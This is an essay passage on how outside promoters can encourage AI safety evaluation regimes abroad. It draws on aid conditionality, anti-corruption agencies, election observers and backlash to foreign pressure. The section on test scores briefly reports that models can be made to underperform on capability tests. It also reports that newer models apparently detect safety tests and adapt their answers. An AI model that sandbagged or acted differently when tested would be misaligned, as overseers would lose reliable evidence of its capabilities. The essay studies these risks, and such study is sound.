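In Devpolicy Blog's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), Terence Wood objected to a companion paper because health and education had improved in most of the poorest countries even though governance had not. Copied institutions may work badly and still be better than none. Wood also doubted the Pritchett group's preferred alternative of paying governments for results and letting them choose the method, because governments too weak to respond would lose aid and their people would suffer. Judging by results is harder still for AI. A donor can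 test whether children have learned to read, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, so a promoter of AI standards has to judge the regime by how it operates.

### Uganda's laws and their enforcement

Uganda's anti-corruption laws scored 99.6 out of 100 with Global Integrity, a non-profit that assesses countries' safeguards against corruption. Mallaney, writing for the organisation shortly before the 2009 edition of its assessments, reported that this was the best score it had recorded. But Uganda's enforcement of those laws was below the global median, and no other country had so wide a gap between the two. Officials rarely checked politicians' asset declarations, for example, and often did not collect them.

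Global Integrity (2011) scored Uganda 98 for its legal framework and 51 for implementation. The overall score of 72 counted as "moderate", so a donor who looked only at the total would have missed the gap between law and practice.

Researchers produced these scores by assessing law and practice separately. The law allowed Ugandans to form groups to campaign against corruption, but in February 2011 the authorities detained activists for handing out leaflets about 20 million shillings that the government had put into MPs' accounts, which the activists called a bribe. Questions about the law usually had a yes or no answer, while many about practice used a scale, so a near-perfect score was easier to get for law. This difference cannot fully explain Uganda's gap, because Global Integrity used the same method elsewhere and found smaller gaps.

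Evidence points to both weak capacity and bad intent. The UNCAC Coalition (2021), a network that monitors the UN convention against corruption, summarised a report by Ugandan campaigners, which found that the country's anti-corruption bodies lacked staff and money. *Effectiveness of anti corruption measures in Uganda* (2024) put more weight on political interference in prosecutions. The anti-corruption research centre U4 found enforcement weakest in grand corruption cases, which involve senior people.

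In 2012, for example, Uganda's auditor general reported that officials in the Office of the Prime Minister had stolen about $12.7 million of aid, and several European donors suspended payments. A court jailed the office's chief accountant. Human Rights Watch reported in 2013 that no minister had ever served a prison sentence for corruption in Uganda, despite many investigations. Cases against ministers are harder to prove, but a shortage of staff alone would not explain why lower-ranking officials go to prison and ministers do not.

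The gap has lasted. Parliament has a committee with a strong mandate to oversee the army, but Transparency International Defence & Security's *GDI 2025 Uganda Country Brief* (2026) found that extensive secrecy still limited the committee's work. The government set up new anti-corruption units in the president's office, yet allAfrica's *Uganda's Corruption Perceptions Index Stalls Amid Global Concerns* (2025) reported that Uganda's score on Transparency International's index had stayed at 26 out of 100. The score fell to 25 a year later. The index measures perceptions, which may lag behind events, but more than a decade of good laws should have had some effect.

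### Why most anti-corruption agencies disappoint

Uganda's experience is common. Many governments have set up agencies modelled on Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption, which broke up organised bribery in the police after 1974. Hong Kong's commission had a large budget and its own investigators, and the courts were willing to convict. Many of the copies had little more than the name and the mandate. In a 2005 study of five African commissions, including Uganda's, Alan Doig, David Watt and Robert Williams concluded that donors had expected young organisations to perform like mature ones, which amounts to premature load bearing.

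The political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi compared countries with and without anti-corruption agencies and found that having one made no clear difference to how well a country controlled corruption. The comparison may understate the agencies' value, because countries with severe corruption have more reason to create them.

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission shows that some of these agencies do work. It could tap phones without court approval and bring cases before a special tribunal, and in its first decade it won nearly every case, including some against ministers and governors. In 2019 parliament placed it under a supervisory board and turned its staff into civil servants. As in Guatemala, the attack came after the commission had threatened powerful people. Such an attack may be better evidence that an agency works than praise from donors.

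Fitting the measures to the problem also seems to help a little. *Aid, Institutions, and the Potential of Anti-Corruption* (Denly 2024) examined 4,303 World Bank projects, 362 of which had anti-corruption plans written specifically for them. Those 362 projects scored 0.14 points higher on a six-point scale than similar projects without such plans. Bank staff chose which projects got a plan, so part of the difference may reflect the attention those projects received.

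### Leaders who invite observers and cheat anyway

Susan Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) explains why leaders who intend to rig an election invite foreigners to watch it. Governments that planned honest elections began inviting observers to prove they were honest, and Western states rewarded them with aid and recognition. Once most honest governments did this, refusing observers looked like a sign that a government planned to cheat. Dishonest leaders then invited observers too and tried to cheat without being caught. By 2006, foreign observers were present at roughly four-fifths of national elections.

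The invitations still had some effect. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers chose polling stations almost at random. Hyde found that the incumbent's first-round vote share was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited. Their presence apparently prevented some fraud. But Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno (2012) found that where reputable observers were present, governments tended to shift to less visible methods of manipulation, such as pressuring courts and the media.

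Leaders can also invite more sympathetic observers. After the second round of Ukraine's presidential election in November 2004, the main European mission said the vote fell short of democratic standards, while observers from a Russian-led group of former Soviet states called it legitimate. A government or company under pressure to have its AI models tested could likewise choose a friendly evaluator.

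If nearly every developer signs the same commitments, a signature will also reveal less about any one developer, though refusing to sign may still be informative.

### When a hollow rule becomes useful

Paper compliance is sometimes worth having, because other people may later invoke the commitments. In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Accords mainly because the agreement recognised Europe's post-war borders, but it also included promises on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow set up a group to monitor those promises, and in Czechoslovakia Charter 77 cited the government's own commitments in criticising it. The authorities imprisoned many of the dissidents in both countries, and the governments stayed in power for more than a decade afterwards.

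Uganda's 1995 constitution guaranteed free speech, but the government continued to charge journalists with sedition. One of them, Andrew Mwenda, challenged the sedition law, and in August 2010 five judges struck it down as unconstitutional.

Something similar may be starting in AI. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group said it had not done so. No court has ruled on the accusation, but California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, so the state can now enforce what was a voluntary promise.

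All these cases depended on a public text specific enough for someone to show that the government or company had broken it, and on people willing to take the risk of saying so. A promoter that expects only paper compliance at first should therefore insist on publication and precise wording. Even that may achieve little for a long time in a country without independent courts or newspapers.

### What is easy to adopt in AI, and what is hard

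A government could adopt most of the outward form of an evaluation regime in a few months.

| Easy to adopt | What has to follow | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's published framework | The developer holds back a model that crosses a threshold | Someone must be able to overrule executives who want to release it |
| A named institute | Government staff test models before release | The developer must grant access, and skilled evaluators can earn far more in industry |
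| A signature on a declaration | Developers change how they test and protect models | The government must make a rule and check that companies follow it |

Even the countries most likely to promote these standards lack some of the harder parts. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's leadership could override the company's safety advisers, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

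American law has no settled procedure for delaying a dangerous model either. The government has used export controls instead, as with Fable 5. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would create a regulator with power to block models, but Congress has not passed any of them. A foreign minister could fairly ask why their country should legislate first.

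The White House agreement of December 2026 is also firmer about the easier steps. It commits the six companies to hiring auditors, but, as Stan reports, they need only "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January to review compliance. This may just be the natural order for building such a system, but a count of completed steps in February would still overstate progress.

### How far companies have kept their promises

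*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the fullest check of an earlier set of promises, found a similar pattern. It scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made from 2023 onwards, using what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

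Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and they never promised to publish evidence for most of these commitments, so a zero may mean only that a company didn't disclose what it did. But the White House had created no way to check, which made undisclosed action look the same as inaction.

For the Seoul commitments, the two most useful assessments are Stelling and colleagues' scores for companies' written frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety practices in general. All the companies in this table signed the commitments.

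| Company | Headquarters | Score for framework | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 33% | C |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | United States | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | 20% | C |
| xAI | United States | 16% | F |
| Naver | South Korea | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% | not graded |
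| Z.ai | China | none published | D− |
| Mistral | France | none published | F |

Western companies did not consistently do better than others. G42's framework came third of the twelve, although SaferAI, which scored the frameworks, had helped to write it. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, signed at Seoul and published nothing. Z.ai got a better overall grade than Mistral and xAI, but the graders attributed this largely to Chinese regulation, since the company had no framework of its own.

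The frameworks scored low partly because Stelling and colleagues used a high standard, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best parts of every existing framework would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%, so companies could score much higher by copying one another, without waiting for new research. The scores cover only the documents, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never describes.

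The Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral said that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since customers can then add their own safeguards. That may explain some of Mistral's grade, but not why the company never published the framework it had promised.

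Evidence on how companies respond to test results is more troubling. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and other outsiders published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), there was no public record of a specific company response, such as a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Governments took up 40 of a slightly larger group of 211 findings, but only one of these led to binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so 86% is an upper limit on the share they ignored. Still, a country could fully copy the best existing evaluation regime and get reports that developers are free to ignore.

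### Telling a working regime from its outward form

The decision rule shows how closely a promoter would have to look. Suppose a working regime costs the target 30 and a hollow one costs 5. The promoter pays for a working regime with a probability of 0.9 and for a hollow one with a probability of p, because it cannot always tell them apart. The target prefers the working regime when

(0.9 − p) × (R − A) > 25.

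If the reward is 100 and the target has no alternative, p must be below 0.65, so the promoter has to refuse payment to more than 35% of hollow regimes. If the target has an alternative worth 50, p must be below 0.4, which raises that share to more than 60%. A promoter with a serious rival therefore needs better inspection as well as a better offer.

Counting laws, staff or published reports will not achieve this. Other evidence is harder to fake, though none of it is proof.

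| What to look for | How a target could fake it |
|---|---|
| The institute tested the country's leading models before release and chose its own tests | By counting brief tests of minor models |
| Its evaluators find a flaw that the promoter already knows about | By borrowing foreign experts for the occasion |
| Developers changed a model after a finding, and the institute tested it again | By reporting only problems that are easy to fix |
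| The institute won a dispute with an important domestic company | By delaying a product that was not ready anyway |

Looking for a known flaw is probably the most practical of these checks. Outside bodies already test medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents they know and comparing the results. A promoter could give an institute a model with a hidden weakness and see whether its staff find it. This would measure skill directly and help to separate lack of capacity from deceit. If evaluators find the promoter's flaw but never report one in a domestic model, they may be under pressure to keep quiet.

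The number of delayed releases is harder to interpret. An institute that has never delayed a release may have no real power, or developers may have been careful because they knew it could delay them. A quota for delays would only encourage pointless ones. A better test would be to examine a case in which the institute and a company disagreed and see who won.

### Why a test score makes a poor condition

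People work to improve whatever number they are rewarded for, so it is risky for a promoter to replace these judgements with a test that every model must pass. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and turned on the full emission controls. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have a particular weakness, because a model passes them by doing badly. A developer can get a low score by building a safer model, but also by allowing the model few attempts, withholding tools, or submitting a version trained to refuse the questions. A national institute whose country's chip supply depends on the result would have little reason to try harder to bring out the model's capabilities.

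The model may also distort the result without anyone intending it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety*, OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

Companies can also change the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber skills. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds. xAI may have had another reason for removing them, but the episode shows that a threshold does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it.

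Keeping the questions secret and changing them often would make cheating harder. A promoter could also make the benefit depend on access instead of a score. For example, it could require developers to give evaluators an unreleased model for several weeks, with its safeguards removed, and let them choose the tests. The developer would gain nothing by testing its own model badly. But governments would find this much harder to accept than a published score, because it would let outsiders study their countries' most advanced systems.

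## Backlash: when pressure makes adoption less likely

Backlash is resistance that outside pressure causes and that leaves a standard weaker than it would have been without the pressure. For example, a government might drop its own plans for an AI testing law because Washington has started to demand one. Backlash does more damage than refusal. If a government refuses a demand it dislikes, such as one to let foreigners study its most advanced AI systems, the promoter has wasted its effort, but the standard is no weaker than before.

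### Telling backlash from its look-alikes

Backlash is easy to confuse with plain refusal or with a crackdown that was coming anyway. Foreign governments usually complain when things are already getting worse, so complaints and crackdowns tend to happen together even when the complaints make no difference. Angry speeches can also mislead, since a president may denounce foreign interference on television while leaving the policy unchanged or quietly doing what the foreigners asked.

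To show that pressure caused the damage, a researcher has to estimate what the same government would have done without the pressure. Some researchers compare countries that came under different amounts of pressure, but these comparisons are weak because promoters choose whom to pressure. Others run survey experiments, in which only some people, chosen at random, read about foreign criticism. This avoids the problem, but the experiments measure opinions rather than policies.

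Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry (2024) point out in *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions* that donors often make threats in private, so the ones that work may never become public. This makes pressure look less effective than it is. But Terman (2016) notes in *Backlash* that most studies of human rights criticism look only for improvement or no change, so they could miss backlash altogether.

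The decision rule produces backlash only if it includes a gain from defiance. Suppose a government would gain 10 at home and lose 15 by passing a law that violates some norm, so it doesn't pass it. A promoter then publicly threatens to withhold aid worth 40 if the law passes. The government thinks there is an even chance that the promoter will follow through, which adds an expected loss of 20. If standing up to foreigners is worth another 30 in popularity, the law now brings gains of 40 and expected losses of 35, and the government passes it. Had the government put the chance at 0.9, the expected losses would have been 51 and it would not have passed the law, so in this example the promoter's worst choice is a public threat that the government only half believes.

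### Why pressure backfires

Leaders can win votes by defying foreigners. In UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, Terman says that people resent foreign instructions, so they reward leaders who resist and turn against those who give in. Kohno, Montinola and Winters ran survey experiments in Myanmar, Nepal and Indonesia. Cheeseman and colleagues report that condemnation and threats to suspend aid could raise support for the criticised policy in these experiments, and that the increase came from the government's own supporters.

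Pressure can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In 2002 a court in northern Nigeria sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery, and a worldwide campaign took up her case. Some of its material got facts wrong and insulted Nigerian Muslims. Aloisi (2024), reviewing Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, recounts that opponents accused local activists of helping foreigners spread falsehoods, and that the activists asked for the campaign to stop. The campaign made the activists' work more dangerous, though an Islamic appeal court still overturned the sentence in 2003.

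A ruler who thinks foreigners want to remove him has a reason to resist, regardless of public opinion. Foreign money for parties, election monitors or campaign groups can look like preparation for a change of government.

Finally, a promoter that breaks its own rule, or enforces it only against enemies, gives the target an easy reply. Terman's dissertation predicts more defiance when the critic lacks credibility, has weak ties with the target, or attacks the country instead of its conduct. Snyder (2019) argues in *Backlash against human rights shaming* that people easily take cultural outsiders' criticism of their customs as contempt.

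Private diplomacy helps when leaders would gain votes from a public quarrel. It does not reassure a ruler who fears losing power, and may look to that ruler more like a plot than public pressure would.

### The reaction against democracy assistance

In January 2006 President Vladimir Putin signed a law requiring non-governmental organisations in Russia to tell the government in advance about every project. *The Backlash Against Democracy Promotion* (Carothers, 2006) described the law as part of a much wider trend of governments expelling or harassing Western groups and forbidding local ones to take foreign money. The "color revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan had helped to trigger the backlash, because many people suspected American-funded groups of organising them.

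Carothers gave the US Senate further reasons that June, in *Responding to the Democracy Promotion Backlash*. The Iraq war had linked democracy promotion with American military power. Washington had also reacted weakly to manipulated elections in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan in 2005, which undercut its criticism of Belarus. Carothers also named causes that had little to do with democracy promoters, including high oil prices and the appeal of China's economic success. Some of the crackdown might therefore have happened anyway, but an expert's reading of events is not enough to establish how much.

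Diplomacy sometimes overcame resistance, as when the United States helped to defeat a Russian proposal to ban Western organisations from having offices in the country. But in 2012 Russia expelled USAID and made politically active groups with foreign funding register as "foreign agents".

*Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) reports that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries passed laws restricting foreign aid to non-governmental groups between 1993 and 2012. The study used event-history analysis to estimate what changes the chance that a country without such a law will adopt one. When aid grew by a factor of about 2.7, the probability of adoption rose by 6.7%. The combination of aid and a competitive election raised it by 11%. Governments often acted soon after winning such an election, when they knew how much trouble non-governmental groups could cause.

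The study measures how much aid a country received, not whether donors set conditions or criticised anyone. It is therefore better evidence that rulers fear foreign-funded opponents than that pressure generally backfires. In OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, the same researchers write that aid only "modestly" increases the risk. They also found, according to Democracy Digest, that the risk was 12–15% lower in countries with about three times the average number of registered international organisations. These organisations may protect local groups by lobbying for them, or tolerant governments may admit more of them.

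Donors did respond to the laws. In *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?*, Dupuy and Prakash (2018) compared 134 countries and found that a restrictive law was associated with a 32% fall in aid from individual donor governments. Chaudhry and Heiss (2025), in *Are Donors Really Responding?*, found that donors also moved money within restrictive countries, away from politically sensitive work and towards causes the regime accepted. Restrictive governments therefore lost some aid, but what they still received was largely the kind they preferred. Many of the same laws would apply to a foreign-funded group that monitors AI companies.

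### Which critics governments listen to

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records and make recommendations. The government under review then says publicly which it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed about 41,000 recommendations from the first two rounds, adjusting for their subject and how much they demanded.

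A government was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when the reviewing government's UN voting record was one standard deviation closer to its own. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points. But friendly governments also made milder recommendations, so they made less use of their greater influence.

Supplying arms made a reviewer more persuasive by 5 or 6 points, but giving aid had no reliable effect. The difference matters for a promoter that hopes supplying chips will make other governments listen. Chips may be closer to arms than to aid, since chips and arms both have few suppliers and involve a long strategic relationship.

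Accepting a recommendation is easy, and Terman and Voeten did not examine whether governments carried any of them out. A government that rejects a recommendation has not necessarily behaved worse as a result. The study therefore shows whose pressure governments resist least, but not how often pressure makes their conduct worse.

### How recipients discipline donors

Cheeseman and colleagues describe an aid suspension as a game in which the recipient can respond by ignoring the donor, changing its behaviour, or trying to make the donor back down. A recipient that chooses the last option can turn public opinion against the donor or move closer to another power. The military leaders who seized power in West Africa between 2021 and 2023 did both, denouncing France while praising Russia.

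Donors have adapted by voicing more of their criticism in private. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found that single-party states and monarchies resisted aid suspensions best, according to a summary by Cheeseman and colleagues.

Cutting aid can also turn people against their own government. When donors withdrew aid from Lebanon over corruption and stalled reforms, public services got worse and citizens held huge protests. The effect depends largely on whether people blame the donor or their own leaders.

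### Uganda's anti-homosexuality laws

In 2009 a Ugandan member of parliament proposed a bill that would have punished some same-sex acts with death. Western donors threatened to cut aid. President Yoweri Museveni said the bill did not reflect his government's views, and the bill stalled for four years. Parliament passed a version with life imprisonment instead of death in December 2013. Museveni signed it in front of journalists in February 2014, days after President Barack Obama had publicly warned him not to. According to Aloisi, the ceremony was meant to show that Uganda had defended its independence.

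Devex's *Donors divided once again on Uganda response* reported that Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden had decided to cut aid to the government. Denmark redirected money to human rights and private-sector groups. The World Bank postponed a $90 million health loan. In August 2014 Uganda's constitutional court struck down the law because parliament had passed it without a quorum, which ended the dispute without Museveni having to give in.

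Uganda's parliament passed a new bill in 2023, with life imprisonment for same-sex acts and death for what it called aggravated homosexuality. Museveni asked for changes, then signed it in May. On 8 August the World Bank halted new public lending to Uganda, saying that the law "fundamentally contradicts" its values, according to The Conversation's *World Bank suspension of Uganda funds over anti-homosexuality law*. Existing projects continued. Museveni accused the Bank of using money to force Uganda to abandon its faith, culture and sovereignty, and said the country would develop with or without loans. In April 2024 the constitutional court upheld most of the law.

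The Bank's stated goal allowed it to resume lending even if Uganda kept the law. That goal, quoted in Devex's *Ugandan activists want donors to review programs after anti-gay law*, was to protect sexual and gender minorities from discrimination "in the projects we finance". Ugandan ministries sent circulars telling officials not to discriminate, and the Bank added safeguards and monitoring to its projects. In June 2025, after almost two years without new loans to Uganda, the Bank judged these measures satisfactory and announced three new projects, although the law was still in place.

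It is harder to say whether foreign pressure made things worse. Most Ugandans supported the law, which *The flag and the stick* (Dasandi and Erez, 2023) calls the problem of the "complicit public". A threat to suspend aid is supposed to change policy (the stick), but it also declares the donor's values (the flag). When most voters favour the abuse, declaring those values can make the threat less effective. One option in *Protecting human rights requires more than aid suspension* is therefore to make the threat in private and state only the values in public.

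UChicago News cites reports that abuses of gay and transgender people increased after Western governments condemned Uganda and Nigeria in 2014. A popular new law might have led to more abuses even without the condemnation. Donors' threats may also have helped delay Uganda's bill from 2009 to 2013. Foreign pressure probably delayed the law and made signing it more popular, but there is no good evidence that Uganda would have a milder law today if donors had said nothing.

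Donors withheld about $300 million over the theft of aid from the Ugandan prime minister's office in 2012, three times as much as they withheld over the 2014 law. Uganda repaid the money stolen from Ireland, and no leader tried to rally the country to defend the theft. The government and many of the donors were the same in both cases, but the public had no reason to side with the government over stolen aid.

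### Pressure that provoked no lasting resistance

Malawi's donors suspended aid in 1992 to force President Hastings Banda to allow opposition parties. Malawians voted for a multiparty system in a referendum the next year, and in 1994 they voted Banda out. As in Kenya, the donors were backing a demand that many citizens were already making. Foreign criticism and domestic protest also preceded Ukraine's reversal over its anti-corruption agencies in 2025.

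Experiments on how voters react to foreign criticism also have conflicting results. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of complying with the Paris climate agreement. Keen (2025) reviews Terman's experiments in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, where criticism of the United States backfired with American respondents. The results may differ because the climate experiments concerned an agreement the United States had joined. If so, a promoter of AI standards might do better to hold a government to its own declaration than to demand a new one, provided the declaration is specific enough.

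Pressure can therefore cause backlash, but it usually does not. Backlash seems most likely when the public agrees with its government and the threat is visible but weak.

### What developing countries object to in AI safety rules

A leader would gain few votes by resisting foreign pressure to test AI for dangerous capabilities, but technological independence is a far more popular cause. Several common objections to foreign AI rules could turn a technical dispute into one about independence.

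One objection is that the rules would keep latecomers behind. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", as Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. He argued that countries must first be able to use the technology's opportunities and take part in the AI economy. Other speakers from developing economies warned that governance could stifle early progress.

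This is a stronger argument against regulating AI in general than against testing frontier models. A rule that starts at 10^25 training operations would affect countries that hope to train their own very large models or that earn money by hosting them, but not a small company in Ulaanbaatar that adapts someone else's model to Mongolian. A promoter could answer much of the objection by exempting smaller models in its offer.

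Another objection is that most countries had no part in writing the rules. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act are gaining momentum without most of the Global Majority, their term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They cite concerns that such rules fit badly with local norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. The African Union's 2024 strategy, for example, raises concerns about electronic waste, data centres' demand for water and the loss of indigenous knowledge, none of which appears in the Seoul commitments. A government with those priorities could reasonably regard tests for biological weapons as a priority for other countries.

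The best-known figure on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. It found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries were party to all of them. The second number partly reflects the choice of initiatives, since one was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, but the first is harder to explain that way.

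But the seven initiatives date from 2019 to May 2024. Since then, about 60 countries have backed the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, though the United States and Britain did not. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance open to every member state. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and 29 countries have signed up as founders of a Chinese-led cooperation organisation. The figure of 118 therefore probably overstates how many countries are outside every forum today. It is less informative about who writes the rules for frontier models. The Seoul text still gives a formal role only to the governments of countries where developers have their headquarters.

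Critics also object that the United States asks for rules it rejects at home. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, compares American AI exports with the 1950s programme that offered nuclear technology in return for American oversight. Pakistan later faced years of sanctions over its nuclear programme, and the essay likens such knowledge to a rented home from which the owner can evict the tenant. It adds that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, rejected multilateral governance at the Indian summit in favour of deals with one country at a time.

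The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the related complaint that export controls leave countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. Its contributors include Chinese technology companies with an interest in ending the controls, but the Pakistani essay shows that the resentment extends beyond China. The charge of hypocrisy fits the United States better than the European Union, which binds its own companies. The charge would be much weaker if Congress required the tests that American diplomats wanted from others.

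So far these objections have not become backlash. There is no well-documented case of a government abandoning an AI testing rule because foreigners had demanded the rule. Backlash could hurt local allies before it affects the rules. Researchers who take foreign grants are particularly vulnerable because opponents could easily describe them as agents of a country trying to hold theirs back.

### Which AI rules could threaten a ruling party

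Tests for dangerous capabilities should provoke less resistance than democracy conditions, because they don't threaten a government's hold on power the way free elections do, and authoritarian governments fear terrorists too. Other parts of an evaluation regime come closer to threatening a ruling party.

| Requirement | What a ruling party might fear | A less threatening version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | Very little | No change needed |
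| Tests of cyber abilities | Foreigners learning what its security services can do | Domestic evaluators share a summary |
| Foreign inspection of data centres | Exposure of surveillance or military work | Inspectors count chips and large training runs, without seeing the data |
| Public incident reports | Evidence that officials or state systems have failed | Confidential reports of defined, severe incidents |
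| Tests of what a model says about politics | Loss of control over information | Leave political content out |

Content tests are the most avoidable source of backlash. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the political system. Chinese developers would have to break the law to do well on a foreign test that marked models down for refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square. Such a test may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't measure whether a model can help build a weapon, and including it in a safety package would give Beijing a good reason to reject everything else.

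Inspection and incident reporting are harder to give up, because a promoter needs them to tell a working regime from one that exists in name only. Confidential reports protect a government from embarrassment, but they also prevent journalists and campaigners from holding it to its promises. Counting chips shows that a large training run took place, but not whether anyone tested the resulting model. A promoter dealing with a nervous government may have to start with these weaker versions and offer less in return.

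## Assistance: paying for capacity instead of paying for policy

A promoter can avoid some of this bargaining by offering assistance instead of conditionality. Assistance helps pay for what a government needs to act on a rule, such as staff, equipment or training, whereas conditionality pays the government to accept the rule. For example, a promoter that trains ten Kenyan evaluators and asks for nothing in return is giving assistance.

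In the decision rule, assistance lowers C, the cost of complying. The earlier target with a middling threat and a middling alternative refuses because complying gains it 0.5 × 50 = 25 but costs it 30. The promoter could win it over by raising the reward from 100 to just over 110, or by covering just over 5 of the cost. Assistance takes less money here because complying raises the target's chance of getting the reward by only 0.5, so each extra unit of reward adds half a unit to the target's gain, while each unit of cost the promoter covers counts in full.

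But assistance can reduce only the part of the burden that money and skills can ease. If 26 of the 30 comes from developers who don't want their releases delayed, the promoter can remove at most 4, and the target still refuses.

Donors often combine the two approaches. The IMF and the EU made setting up an anti-corruption bureau a condition of their support for Ukraine, and foreign donors then helped to train the bureau's staff. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the assistance or the condition produced the result.

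### What American democracy programmes achieved

The best evidence on assistance of this kind comes from democracy assistance, which pays for elections, courts, parties, media or civic groups. *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2007) used USAID's budget records to separate democracy programmes from other American aid. It estimated a trend for each country, based partly on its income and its history of democracy, and checked whether countries did better than their trend when USAID spent more on democracy.

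An extra $10 million from USAID raised a country's score by about a quarter of a point on Freedom House's 13-point scale of political freedom. The average country was gaining only 0.04 points a year, so the increase equalled about six years of ordinary progress. However, USAID spent an average of only $2.3 million per country per year, which would have added about 0.06 points. No other kind of aid had a detectable effect, though the data on other donors were poor.

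USAID may have favoured countries that were about to become more democratic anyway. To test this, Finkel and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between countries and for the possibility that a country's level of democracy determined its funding, and the effect stayed about the same size. Vanderbilt University's *U.S. assistance for democracy building still working* (2007) reports that, in a second phase of the research, an extra $10 million a year for governance programmes raised a country's governance score by about 0.7 points out of 100.

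*Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect fell "dramatically" after 2001. Democracy Digest quotes figures from Samantha Power, then the head of USAID, for a 100-point index of electoral democracy. $10 million was associated with a gain of 7 points between 1992 and 2000, but a third of a point between 2001 and 2014, about 95% less.

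The later programmes achieved more where the United States gave little security assistance and had previously spent little on democracy. They also worked better in countries midway between autocracy and democracy than in countries where democracy was declining. The finding on security assistance suggests that American officials pressed less hard for democracy where they also wanted military cooperation. Help with AI testing might likewise achieve least where the promoter has a more urgent aim, such as keeping a military base or completing a data-centre deal.

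### Why reviews of the research disagree

Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin (2021), in *Does aid support democracy*, systematically reviewed the quantitative research, using fixed rules to find studies. They concluded that democracy assistance generally helps democracy, and that its effect depends on politics in the receiving country. They found limited evidence on the best way to deliver it.

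A 2013 meta-analysis of more than 500 statistical estimates was much less favourable. It found that development aid had, on average, no effect or a negative effect on democracy, except in the formerly communist countries of Europe, where the effect was positive.

The two reach different conclusions mainly because they cover different kinds of aid. The meta-analysis deals largely with aid as a whole, most of which pays for roads, clinics, schools and the like. Gisselquist and colleagues report that rich donor countries spent only about 10% of their aid on democracy in 2018. If that tenth helped and the rest did nothing, a study of total aid could easily miss the effect. General aid may also do some harm, because a government that can rely on foreign money has less need to satisfy its taxpayers.

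This does not explain the whole disagreement. Gisselquist and colleagues found that general development aid was also positively associated with democracy, though less strongly than democracy assistance. The meta-analysis found signs that researchers and journals published striking results more readily than dull ones, which could make a review of published work too optimistic. The European exception may be due as much to conditions as to aid, since many of those countries were trying to join the EU at the time.

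### An experiment in the EU's aid budget

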